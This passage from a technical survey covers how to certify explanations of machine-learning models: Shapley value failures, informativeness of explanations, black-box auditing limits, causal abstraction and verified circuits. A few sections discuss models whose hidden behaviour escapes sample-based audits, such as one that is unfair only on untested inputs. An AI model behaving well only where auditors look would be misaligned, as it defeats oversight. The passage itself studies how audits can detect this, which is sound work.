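Consent therefore has the largest absolute score, although it is the only entry that did not contribute to the outcome. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for every number of features from four up. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree with the same fault.

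Shapley values can also miss causes. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a function that could describe a bank that uses its own credit rating for existing customers and an agency's rating for new ones. Suppose the bank approves an existing customer who has good ratings from both. Being an existing customer is part of a cause of her approval, because the bank would have rejected her if she had been a new customer with a bad agency rating, but not if only one of those facts had changed. Yet the Shapley value of being an existing customer is zero, because two effects cancel out. Learning that she is an existing customer raises the chance of approval by 1/4 if we know only the bank's rating, lowers it by 1/4 if we know only the agency's, and otherwise has no effect.

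If causes are defined as minimal changes, even exact Shapley values fail both guarantees. Approximating them adds errors. In tests on small models, the SHAP software ranked all the features in the same order as the exact values for only 113 of 3,200 inputs.

Shapley values satisfy the basic guarantee on Woodward's wording, because a feature that the model never uses always gets a value of zero. Consent is a cause on that wording, though not on Baron's, because it would have made a difference to a customer with one document missing.

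It is also unclear how common these faults are. Huang and Marques-Silva prove lower bounds on the number of affected functions, but the bounds are loose. For five features, the bound guarantees only that a relevant feature gets a zero score in at least 14 of about 4.3 billion functions. Their earlier computer search of functions with three or four features suggested that the faults were far from rare.

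### What people can infer from an explanation

An explanation can be true and still reveal almost nothing about how the model treats other inputs. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give this a precise definition. Let F be the class of models that a person considers possible, f the actual model and x₀ the input. The person can narrow down F in two steps:

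before = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}
after = {g in before : the same explanation is valid for g at x₀}.

The set "before" contains the models consistent with the prediction, and "after" contains those also consistent with the explanation. The explanation is *informative* if, for a large enough finite random sample of other inputs, there is a positive probability that the models in "after" can produce fewer patterns of outputs on the sample than the models in "before".

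Gradients fail this test if F contains all differentiable functions. For any model that agrees with the prediction at x₀ and any finite sample of other inputs, we can give the model the reported gradient by altering it only in a tiny region around x₀ that contains none of the sample. Its outputs on the sample stay the same, so the gradient does not rule out any pattern of outputs there. The argument works even if every function in F is within a small distance of a straight line, because tiny wiggles can give the gradient at a single point any value.

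If the gradient's rate of change is bounded, two functions with different gradients at x₀ also have different outputs near x₀. A random sample might include some of those nearby inputs, so the gradient is informative. Similarly, gradients are informative for polynomials of bounded degree with bounded coefficients, but not for the class of all polynomials.

Whether a counterfactual explanation is informative depends on whether the search for it is exact. An arbitrary counterfactual reveals the model's decision at one other point. A sufficiently flexible model can make that decision there and behave in any way elsewhere, so the explanation is uninformative for deep decision trees and continuous functions. It is informative for trees of bounded depth, because such a tree has few leaves and must use one for the counterfactual, so fewer remain to fit the sample.

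The *nearest* counterfactual is informative even for the rich classes, because it shows that every closer input gets the original decision. This is another reason to prefer exact searches. A solver that finds the smallest distance to within a margin is almost as informative, since it proves that no input in a slightly smaller region reverses the decision.

SHAP is similarly informative for trees of bounded depth but not for trees of any depth. Günther and colleagues show that it can be uninformative even for models that add up separate functions of single features, where SHAP correctly recovers each feature's contribution. If those functions can be arbitrarily deep trees, knowing their values at one input does not restrict their values at other inputs. Receiving any finite number of explanations does not help either.

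These theorems do not refute either of Baron's guarantees, because an uninformative explanation can still be accurate. The definition of "informative" is also strict, since it counts only models that the explanation rules out with certainty. Someone who considers wildly irregular models unlikely could still learn something from a gradient. The results also assume that inputs vary continuously, so a random sample almost never contains the counterfactual. If a form allowed only sixteen possible applications, a sample could easily contain it, and any counterfactual would be informative.

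### Rankings that should survive retraining

Developers often retrain a model on the same data with different random choices. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask whether one ranking of features by importance can be right for all the resulting models. Let φⱼ(f) be the importance of feature j in model f. They want a ranking to be:

- *faithful*: if φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f), the ranking puts j above k
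- *stable*: the ranking is the same for every model that the training could produce
- *complete*: for every pair of features, the ranking puts one above the other.

The theorem assumes that there are two correlated features, j and k, on which two of the models disagree, so that φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) but φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′). The proof has four lines:

1. By completeness, the ranking puts one of the two features above the other. Suppose it is j.
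2. By stability, the ranking also puts j above k for the model f′.
3. By faithfulness to f′, it must put k above j, which is a contradiction.
4. If the ranking puts k above j instead, the same argument applied to f gives a contradiction.

Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step. The proof is short because the conclusion follows easily from the assumption that models disagree. This assumption is plausible for correlated features. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in one model produces another that is just as accurate but reverses their importance. The researchers surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them.

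"Faithful" has a weaker meaning here than in Baron's basic guarantee. It requires only that the ranking agree with the importance scores, whether or not those scores reflect real causes. "Complete" also has a different meaning, since a ranking of every feature could be complete without revealing which features caused a particular decision.

The theorem applies to explanations meant to hold across retrained models. The contradiction requires a second model f′ that conflicts with the first, so it does not arise when there is only one model. A certificate for the model that actually rejected an applicant therefore remains possible.

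In one example from Caraker and colleagues, a lender retrains its model 20 times, and SHAP ranks income as the main factor about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio the other half. They describe a compliance report based on one of these models as a coin flip. But if retraining changes what the model relies on, an accurate notice to a rejected applicant should change as well. It may be unfair for the reasons for a rejection to depend on a random seed, but that unfairness comes from the choice of model and would remain even if every explanation were correct.

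### Methods that see only inputs and outputs

An auditor can find every cause among the entries on the bank's form by running the model on all sixteen applications, without looking inside it. Problems arise when there are too many inputs to try, or when the question is about what happens between input and output.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that explanation methods with access only to a model's inputs and outputs are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness", which requires the model to apply the same criteria to people from different protected groups. For any such method, they describe a model that treats real applicants unfairly but gives the same outputs as a fair model on the inputs that the method tries. The method must therefore give the same explanations for both models.

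This conclusion is stronger than the proof supports, because the proof requires the method to miss the inputs on which the model is unfair. The bank's sixteen applications form eight pairs that differ only in marital status, so running all sixteen is enough to prove that the model ignores marital status. The limit still applies to larger forms.

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves a related result about testing on samples. Suppose an input v is zero in every case the testers might draw, and two models are identical except that the first ignores v and the second gives it a large weight. The models return the same outputs on every test case, so they have the same accuracy and the same values on any other measure based on those outputs. They behave differently once v starts to vary in real use. No test based on such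 samples can detect the second model more often than it raises false alarms about the first.

Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that detecting the difference requires access to the model's structure. This is correct for the class of tests they define, but an auditor who can submit any input could also set v to one and see whether the output changes. Intervening on the input can therefore expose a hidden cause that passive testing misses, provided the auditor knows where to look. Finding the cause this way becomes difficult when the hidden behaviour depends on a rare combination of many inputs.

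For questions about the internal mechanism, even trying every input may not be enough. The bank's formula is logically equivalent to

approve = (income OR savings) AND (income OR postcode).

A program that used this version would make the same decision on all sixteen applications, with the same entries as causes, so no experiment on the form could reveal which version the bank runs. But an engineer could not find the "second route" variable in this program, because it never computes "savings AND postcode".

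He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, turn this observation into a general theorem. Let D* be the information that each trial provides, under the best choice of experiments, for distinguishing the actual mechanism from the closest one that would make a given claim false. Suppose we want to certify the claim with a probability of at most α of doing so wrongly. If D* is zero, no amount of data allows us to certify it with a probability greater than α, even if it is true. If D* is positive, any procedure that is sure to certify the claim needs, on average, at least

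ln(1/α) / D*

trials. With α at 5% and D* at 0.01, this is about 300 trials.

In one example, a network with feedback loops and a simple chain have the same output probabilities for every input when the output is read after a fixed delay. Trials that record only that output therefore give no evidence about which network is which. Recording one internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four trials.

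Looking inside a model does not always reveal which mechanism it uses. He and colleagues also show that leaving one of the four units unrecorded can make quite different mechanisms indistinguishable. *SIFT* (2026), which concerns the reasoning text of language models, makes a similar point about interventions. If a test uses only a fixed set of interventions, its result depends only on the model's responses to them, so two mechanisms that respond identically must get the same result, however much data the researchers collect. The same limit applies to a patching experiment that never changes the components on which two proposed mechanisms differ.

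### How to get around the limits

Restricting the class of models makes many explanations more useful. In a linear model, for example, attributions show how the output depends on each feature, unless the feature is at its baseline average. Günther and colleagues recommend telling recipients about any such restriction, because an explanation is informative only to someone who knows the model is simple.

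However, even for a simple model, scores may not identify the right causes. The bank that switches between two credit ratings uses a decision tree with only two levels of questions. SHAP is informative for trees this shallow, but here it gives part of a cause a score of zero.

*Giving up stability* means explaining the model that made the decision and accepting that the explanation might be different for another version. This seems right for individual decisions. However, a certificate expires when the developer retrains the model, and a lender would have to keep the old version to answer later questions about its decisions.

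*Reporting ties* suits a different purpose, such as learning which features tend to matter in models trained on a dataset. Caraker and colleagues average the importance scores from many trained models so that interchangeable features get roughly equal scores. They report that with 25 or more models, the order of two features changes less than 1% of the time.

An average can misdescribe the model in use, though. Lasso, a form of regression, tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. If half the trained models use only income and half use only the debt-to-income ratio, the average assigns importance to both, so it wrongly presents one of them as a cause of any given model's output.

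*Using the model's internals* can settle questions about mechanisms and helps identify which inputs caused an output. A verifier covers inputs that nobody has run, so a model cannot escape detection by behaving well only on the inputs an auditor tries.

*Reporting sets of causes in place of scores* avoids the problems with attributions. For the customer who got no reminder, the list has each of the three documents as a separate entry and omits her consent. Someone with a narrower question can also test the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which can be more reliable than inferring the answer from scores.

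One could still turn the sets back into scores. Huang and Marques-Silva suggest ranking features by how often they appear in abductive explanations, giving smaller explanations more weight, so that irrelevant features always get zero. This requires finding all the explanations, and there may be exponentially many. A different formula is unlikely to avoid the difficulty, because computing any score that is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant would also solve the feature relevancy problem. That problem is NP-hard even for some logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute.

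## Proving that a simpler causal model describes a network

A list of the inputs that caused a decision leaves out the steps in between. For example, the same entries on the form cause the decision in both equivalent versions of the bank's formula, but the two versions compute different intermediate results. To explain such steps, researchers propose a simpler causal model with a few readable variables, then try to show that interventions have the same effects in both the model and the network. If they do, the simpler model is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

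*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory on which most of this research relies. It notes that in one sense we already know every causal fact about a network, because its weights and activation functions determine everything it does. But nobody can read an explanation at that level. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that a causal abstraction linking the network to a readable model could serve as a "gold standard" of interpretability.

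### Matching a network to a simpler model

Take a small network that adds three whole numbers, x, y and z, each between 1 and 10. It has two hidden units, a and b:

a = 2x + 2y
b = z
output = a/2 + b.

Someone proposes that the network first adds x and y, and then adds z to the result. As a causal model, the proposal is

P = X + Y
O = P + Z.

Comparing the two requires an *alignment*, which assigns each variable of the simpler model its own non-overlapping group of units and a map from that group's activations to the variable's values. Here P is assigned unit a, and its map divides the unit's activation by two. X, Y, Z and O correspond directly to the network's inputs and output. Unit b corresponds to nothing in the simpler model, so the alignment leaves it out.

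Let N be the network, S the simpler model and τ the map from states of the network to states of the simpler model. For an intervention i on the network, let ω(i) be the corresponding intervention on the simpler model. S is an exact abstraction of N if every intervention i that the alignment covers satisfies

τ(state of N after i) = state of S after ω(i).

In other words, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate its state, or translate the intervention first and carry it out on the simpler model. For instance, setting a to 14 must have the same effect on the output as setting P to 7.

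### One interchange intervention, and a million

Some activations have no clear meaning in the simpler model. For example, no input makes a equal to 7, because a is always even. Geiger and colleagues therefore focus on *interchange interventions*, a form of patching that uses only activations the network produces. One runs the network on a *base* input but replaces the activations of some units with those from a *source* input.

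Let the base be (2, 3, 4) and the source (6, 1, 5).

- On the base, a = 10 and b = 4, so the output is 9.
- On the source, a = 14.
- On the base with a set to 14, the network's output is 14/2 + 4 = 11.
- In the simpler model, the source gives P = 7. Adding the base's Z = 4 gives O = 11, which matches.

A second network has hidden units c = x and d = y + z and outputs c + d. It returns the correct sum for every input, so ordinary testing cannot distinguish it from the first network, but an interchange with the same base and source can. The simpler model predicts 11 for this interchange. The second network gives 6 + 7 = 13 if we align P with c, 2 + 6 = 8 if we align P with d, and 12 if we align P with both, so none of these alignments works.

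A proof that the first network's alignment is exact must cover every case. The 1,000 possible inputs form 1,000,000 pairs of a base and a source, but many pairs repeat the same test because a has only 19 possible values. That leaves 19,000 distinct interventions. For this network, algebra can replace testing them all, because the network and the simpler model both return a/2 + z whatever value a takes.

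Geiger and colleagues exhaustively checked a network that compares two pairs of shapes. The network should output "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The simpler model has one intermediate variable for each pair, which records whether its shapes are the same. With three shapes in four positions, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. Replacing either variable's value under a base input with its value under a source input gives 81² = 6,561 combinations. Replacing both, each from its own source, gives 81³ = 531,441. The researchers had chosen the network's weights by hand to implement the simpler model, and they confirmed by running the check in code that the abstraction was exact.

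With N possible inputs and k intermediate variables, replacing all the variables at once gives N^(k+1) combinations. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word sentences, so even one intermediate variable would require 10⁸⁰ tests. At that scale, a guarantee requires a proof that covers many cases together, such as one from a verifier.

### What an exact abstraction guarantees

An exact abstraction correctly predicts the effect of every intervention it covers, which supports a version of Baron's basic guarantee. If changing P changes O in the simpler model, the corresponding change to unit a changes the network's output, so P stands for a real cause.

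Such a proof does not guarantee that the explanation is complete, at least for the network's own units. Unit b affects the output, but the simpler model has no variable for it. The omission is deliberate, since an explanation that kept every unit would be as hard to read as the network. Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment amounts to dropping some variables, merging others into groups and merging some of their values. In the example, P = 7 stands for 6 + 1, 5 + 2 and every other sum that equals 7.

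Two extreme cases show how little the matching condition requires. A model with no intermediate variables is an exact abstraction of any network with the same outputs, but it doesn't describe what happens inside the network. At the other extreme, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a circuit is always a valid interpretation of itself, although not a useful one.

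Merging values can also create mismatches that appear only under intervention. One of Geiger and colleagues' examples is a network that finds the larger of two numbers by adding their difference to their sum and halving the result. They replace the difference with a yes-or-no variable that records which number is larger, and let the output be that number. They present the result as an exact abstraction, but this seems to be a mistake. If the base is (5, 2) and the source is (1, 9), replacing the base's difference with the source's difference of 8 makes the network return (7 + 8)/2 = 7.5. In the simpler model, the source's value is "the second number is larger", so the output is the base's second number, 2. The two models agree on every input without an intervention, but to match under interventions too, the simpler one needs to keep the size of the difference.

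An exact abstraction also does not show that a network has already carried out a step. Suppose a third network stores x, y and z in three hidden units and adds them only at the output. If we align P with the first two units together and let the map add their activations, every interchange intervention matches, yet no hidden unit contains x + y. The abstraction establishes that the stored values of x and y affect the output only through their sum. By the same reasoning, a model that adds y and z first is also an exact abstraction of this network.

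### Scores from sampled interventions

Trained networks rarely keep a variable in a single unit. Suppose two units contain x + y + z and x + y − z. Half their total is x + y, which neither unit contains on its own. Researchers can test for such cases by changing coordinates, swapping one new coordinate between base and source, and changing back. *Distributed alignment search* uses gradient descent to learn a rotation of the activations that makes the network's outputs after interchanges match the simpler model's predictions as often as possible.

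The usual measure of success is *interchange intervention accuracy*:

accuracy = interchanges with the predicted output / interchanges tested.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied this method to a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. Up to layer 4, they could locate each of the three numbers separately, which suggests that the model had not yet added any of them. By layer 11, only the total remained. Between those layers, the hypothesis that the model adds the first two numbers first was only partly accurate, though more accurate than the hypotheses that it starts with a different pair. Pîslar and colleagues think this hypothesis does best because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it cannot use the third number while processing the second.

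The hypothesis that the model has already added all three numbers scored perfectly at every layer, including the early ones. As the third network above shows, if a layer contains all three numbers, a map can add them whether or not the model has. Pîslar and colleagues therefore call this hypothesis trivial.

A high score is not a guarantee, even for an informative hypothesis. Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 of the million pairs at random and every one matches. At 95% confidence, up to about 300 of the million could still fail. An average can also hide a pattern in the failures. The network could differ from the hypothesis whenever z is 10 and match it otherwise, and the hypothesis would still score 90%. Its explanation of the sum 2 + 3 + 10 would then be wrong every time.

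*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Puyin, Tan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by separating the inputs that an explanation handles well from those it handles poorly. The poorly explained inputs can reveal a variable that the simpler model lacks. In a simple logic task, repeating the procedure recovered the whole simpler model from scratch. Pîslar and colleagues instead assign different simple models to different inputs, and leave some inputs with no explanation of the intermediate steps. They found that demanding greater accuracy leaves fewer inputs explained. For a guarantee, explaining fewer inputs more accurately seems the right choice, since someone could then check every interchange within the smaller set.

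### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

A high score may also come from the map instead of the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the change of coordinates can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
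- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Every output is still achievable from every layer, given the right activations.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The proof uses the second condition to build a kind of lookup table. Each input produces a different pattern of activations, so the pattern determines what value any proposed variable should have, even if the network never uses that variable. An interchange produces combinations of coordinates that no ordinary input would. The map has to convert these back into activations, but nothing fixes which ones, so one can choose activations that make the network return whatever the algorithm predicts.

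The second condition excludes some networks. The network with units c = x and d = y + z has identical activations for the inputs (2, 3, 4) and (2, 4, 3), although x + y is 5 for the first and 6 for the second. No map, however complicated, can recover x + y from this layer. But Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers, the networks behind current language models, almost certainly lose no information when their weights are random, if one ignores rounding.

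The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. They compared maps that select individual neurons, linear maps (rotations and reflections) and non-linear maps made from invertible neural networks. Their first task was to compare two pairs, as before, but with lists of numbers in place of shapes. With linear maps, two candidate algorithms fitted less well in the network's third layer. With non-linear maps, both fitted almost perfectly in every layer. The fit of a third algorithm, which copies the first object, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that even the non-linear map was too small to fit this algorithm.

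The theorem does not cover untrained networks, because they do not solve the task, but the experiments included them. With the most complex map, an untrained network for comparing pairs reached more than 80%. Sutter and colleagues also tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences like the one about John and Mary. The proposed algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded which of the two names the sentence repeats. Non-linear maps reached 100% on models with random weights at all four sizes tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models could not do the task even after training.

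A match between the simpler model and the network technically satisfies the condition for an abstraction even if the interventions have the predicted effects only because the map defines them to have those effects. Similarly, grouping marital status with income technically makes marital status part of a cause.

One way to prevent this is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues tested whether this works by training networks to use one of two equivalent formulas, which are related in the same way as the two versions of the bank's formula:

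(A AND B) OR (B AND C)
B AND (A OR C).

In a network trained to store the intermediate results of the first formula in its second layer, linear maps in that layer gave that formula a nearly perfect score and the other about 75%. In a network trained on the second formula, the first scored about 65%. With non-linear maps, the differences almost disappeared. Linear maps also performed better on the Pythia models, where their scores roughly followed the largest model's ability to do the task during training.

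Linear maps therefore seem much safer, but relying on them assumes that networks encode concepts linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are encoded non-linearly. A search limited to linear maps could miss a mechanism that uses these concepts, so finding no match does not prove that the mechanism is absent. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself, which suggests that even these maps can learn part of the answer.

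Another reply is to require the map to work on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a good map for the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear one fairly well. This is good evidence that the first map had depended on particular names. In the test with two logical formulas, however, non-linear maps fitted the wrong formula even on interchanges kept out of their training. A map can therefore generalise to new examples of the same kind without showing which mechanism the network uses.

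### Many explanations of one small network

Restricting the maps still leaves more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so it was small enough to search its circuits exhaustively.

They first removed everything outside each possible circuit and checked whether the circuit still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 such labelings, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

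Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR has many equivalent formulas, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They tested only two candidate algorithms but found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. So neither the algorithm nor its location in the network was unique.

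As the number of units per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment of the second kind, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

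These counts may overstate the problem. The search did not require circuits to be minimal, so adding a unit that makes no difference to a circuit that computes XOR can produce another valid circuit. XOR also has only four input combinations, which place few constraints on how one labels a unit. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but only up to about four gates. They also report that choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one, so removing superfluous units would probably not solve the problem.

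Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that people who want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. The network that stores x, y and z is a simple example. "It adds x and y first" and "it adds y and z first" contradict each other about the order of the computation, but both are true as claims about the effects of interventions.

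So several explanations can be acceptable for Baron's basic guarantee, if each is exact and people read it as a claim about interventions. Non-uniqueness is a bigger problem for the complete guarantee, because finding one perfect circuit gives no reason to think it is the only one.

### Uniqueness under stated assumptions

Some researchers have looked for conditions under which only one simpler model is possible. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) consider systems with many low-level variables that affect one another only through a few hidden factors. They prove that these factors form a causal abstraction of the system. Researchers can therefore learn the simpler model from measurements without first guessing an algorithm.

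To guarantee a unique solution, they add an *anchor assumption*. Roughly, each factor needs some low-level variables that influence only that factor, and some that only that factor influences. For example, if x + y were a factor, at least one variable would have to affect the others only through that sum, and at least one would have to depend on that sum and no other factor. Researchers don't need to know which variables these are. Under the full set of assumptions, any solution is the true model of the factors, up to simple changes such as renaming or rescaling them.

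Saulus and colleagues checked the theory in simulations where they knew the right answer. They also applied the method to a network trained on arithmetic, but could assess that result only qualitatively. The theorem's assumptions may be hard to satisfy in ordinary networks, where each unit typically feeds into every unit of the next layer. Anyone using the theorem to guarantee an explanation would have to show that these assumptions hold for their network.

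Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, start with a network whose activations are already divided into blocks, one for each concept. They prove that two kinds of change to this description preserve every exact abstraction built on the blocks. One can re-express a block's contents in any reversible way, or move coordinates to new positions while keeping track of which concept they belong to. Any change that is not a combination of these breaks at least one abstraction.

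Mixing two blocks can complicate interventions even when no information is lost. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1 and represent separate concepts, and a new description uses y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and y₂ = x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying the current value of y₂ into y₁, rather than setting one variable to a fixed value. Recovering the first concept also requires both y₁ and y₂.

In a small experiment with artificial data, Zaghw and colleagues transferred interventions between separately trained networks, and the effects stayed approximately the same. The theorem explains why a concept can have the same causal role in two networks that organise it differently within a block. But it takes the blocks and the simpler model as given, so it does not rule out the competing circuits and algorithms that Méloux and colleagues found.

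## Certificates computed for one network, by solver and by sampling

Researchers usually test a circuit by running it on a sample of inputs, with everything outside it set to zero or to average values. A circuit can match the network on every input in the sample but stop matching when a few pixels change slightly. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to find circuits that provably match a network on every input in a continuous region. For networks too large for a verifier, random sampling can still provide a weaker certificate, which covers most cases with a stated level of confidence.

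### Checking a circuit and a network together

Hadad and colleagues take a few images and let every pixel vary by up to a small amount ε, which gives a region containing infinitely many inputs. A circuit C matches the network N on this region if, for every input z in it,

|C(z) − N(z)| ≤ δ.

Here δ is a tolerance chosen in advance, and the units outside the circuit keep fixed values, such as zero.

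Verifiers work on one network at a time, but this condition involves two networks, so Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. Both halves receive the same input, and the verifier searches the region for an input on which their outputs differ by more than δ. If it proves that none exists, the circuit has a certificate.

Fixed values are a weak point of this check, because a unit that researchers set to zero may never be zero in normal use. Hadad and colleagues also certify circuits over a range of patched values. The circuit receives the original image x, while the full network receives any image z from the region. Extra connections copy the activations of all units outside the circuit from the full network into the circuit's half. The verifier must prove that the circuit's output stays within δ of the full network's normal output on x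 for every z in the region. A version with three copies lets the input and the patched values vary at the same time.

### Four grades of minimality

The whole network always matches itself, so a certificate is only informative if the circuit is small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four senses in which a circuit can be minimal, and illustrate them with a network that has two yes-or-no inputs and six components:

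v₁ = x₂
v₂ = v₃ = x₁
v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂ = 0.

The output is the XOR of all six, so it is true when an odd number of them are true. The two copies of x₁ cancel out, as do v₄ and v₅, so the network returns x₂. Removing a component means leaving it out of the XOR. A circuit matches the network if it returns x₂ for all four inputs.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some component breaks the match | all six components |
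| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks the match | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | removing any component or group of components breaks the match | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | no matching circuit has fewer components | {v₁} |

(The paper's own example of a quasi-minimal circuit is v₁ to v₅, but that circuit is also locally minimal. The full network separates the two grades, because v₆ can go and v₁ cannot.)

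The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} shows why local minimality is a weak requirement. Removing v₂ or v₃ alone leaves a stray copy of x₁, which changes the output. Removing both leaves v₁, which is enough to preserve the output.

### When one pass is enough

The usual way to find a small circuit is a greedy search, which starts with the whole network, tries removing each component in turn, and leaves it out if the remaining circuit still matches. On the XOR network, this search removes v₆ and then stops, because removing any one of the other five components breaks the match. The resulting circuit has five components, although a circuit with one component would also match.

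The algorithm gets stuck because adding a component can break a match. The circuit {v₁} matches, but {v₁, v₂} does not. Hadad and colleagues call a check *monotonic* if this never happens, so that any circuit containing a matching circuit also matches. They prove that the greedy algorithm then always ends with a subset-minimal circuit:

1. Suppose the algorithm returns C, but a smaller circuit C′ inside C also matches.
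2. Pick a component that is in C but not in C′. The algorithm tried to remove it at some point and found that the match broke.
3. The circuit left by that attempted removal contained all of C′. By monotonicity it must have matched, which is a contradiction.

One pass was also enough to find an abductive explanation, because fixing more features never breaks a guarantee about the decision. Whether circuits have this monotonicity depends on the kind of patching, and setting units to zero does not ensure it. Hadad and colleagues give a small network whose output is u − v + w, where u, v and w all equal the input whenever it is positive. For positive inputs, setting any one unit to zero changes the output, but setting both u and v to zero does not.

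They prove that the combined check is monotonic if the patched values come from a region at least as large as the input region, and if the network's activations are *closed under concatenation*. The second condition means that if one input in the region produces certain activations in some units, and another input produces certain activations in other units, a single input produces both sets of activations.

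Ordinary layered networks are unlikely to meet this last condition, because the activations in one layer determine those in the next. The first layer's activations for one image can occur together with the second layer's activations for another only if both images produce the same second-layer activations. The claim that the circuits are subset-minimal depends on this condition, but the certificates that a circuit matches do not.

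Letting each patched unit vary independently over a range that includes every value it could take, even when other units are patched, would probably restore monotonicity. Adding a unit to the circuit would then replace an arbitrary value from the range with one particular value from it. This stricter check would tend to produce larger circuits. Repeating the greedy pass until it removes no more units takes less computation and gives a locally minimal circuit under any check.

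For monotonic checks, Hadad and colleagues also use the hitting-set duality from formal explainability to find a lower bound on the size of any matching circuit. In some runs on a network that classifies handwritten digits, the greedy circuit was the same size as the bound. Each bound took thousands of calls to the verifier, even though the search covered only groups of up to three units whose removal breaks the match.

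### What the verified circuits cost

The main experiments used four small image networks. One estimates an aircraft's position from pictures of a runway (TaxiNet), and the other three recognise handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). For each network, Hadad and colleagues ran two versions of the greedy algorithm on at least 100 small batches of images. One version tested each removal on the images alone, while the other had the verifier check the whole region around those images. Both set the removed parts to zero.

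| Network | Components | Size of sampled circuits | Sampled circuits that held over the region | Size of verified circuits | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

All the verified circuits held over the region. The sampled circuits took less than a second each.

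When the patched values varied instead of the input, the results were similar:

| Network | Held after zero patching | Held after average-value patching | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 3 minutes |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 12 minutes |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 48 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 90 minutes |

These percentages exclude cases in which the verifier timed out. Timeouts were rare in most tests but came to 31% for CIFAR-10 in the second table.

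A circuit fails if even one input or set of patched values in the region takes it past the tolerance, so the low scores do not mean that sampled circuits usually disagree with the network. The sampling baseline was also weak, because each circuit had to match the network on only three images. Testing a few thousand random points from the region would have been a fairer baseline.

A certificate also depends on which output is compared. The main tests on the three classifiers compare only the correct label's score, so a certified circuit could still score a different label higher. On the digit network, Hadad and colleagues also tried requiring the correct label to keep at least half its lead over the runner-up. This requirement held for 73% of the sampled circuits, and the verified circuits averaged 12 units.

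Larger regions need larger circuits. For the digit network, increasing ε from 0.005 to 0.05 raised the average verified circuit from 14.5 to 28.8 of the 34 units. For TaxiNet, an ε of 0.01 already required an average of 7.9 of the 8 components. A certificate that covers more inputs may therefore be less useful as an explanation, because the circuit includes nearly the whole network.

### A sufficient circuit can omit causes

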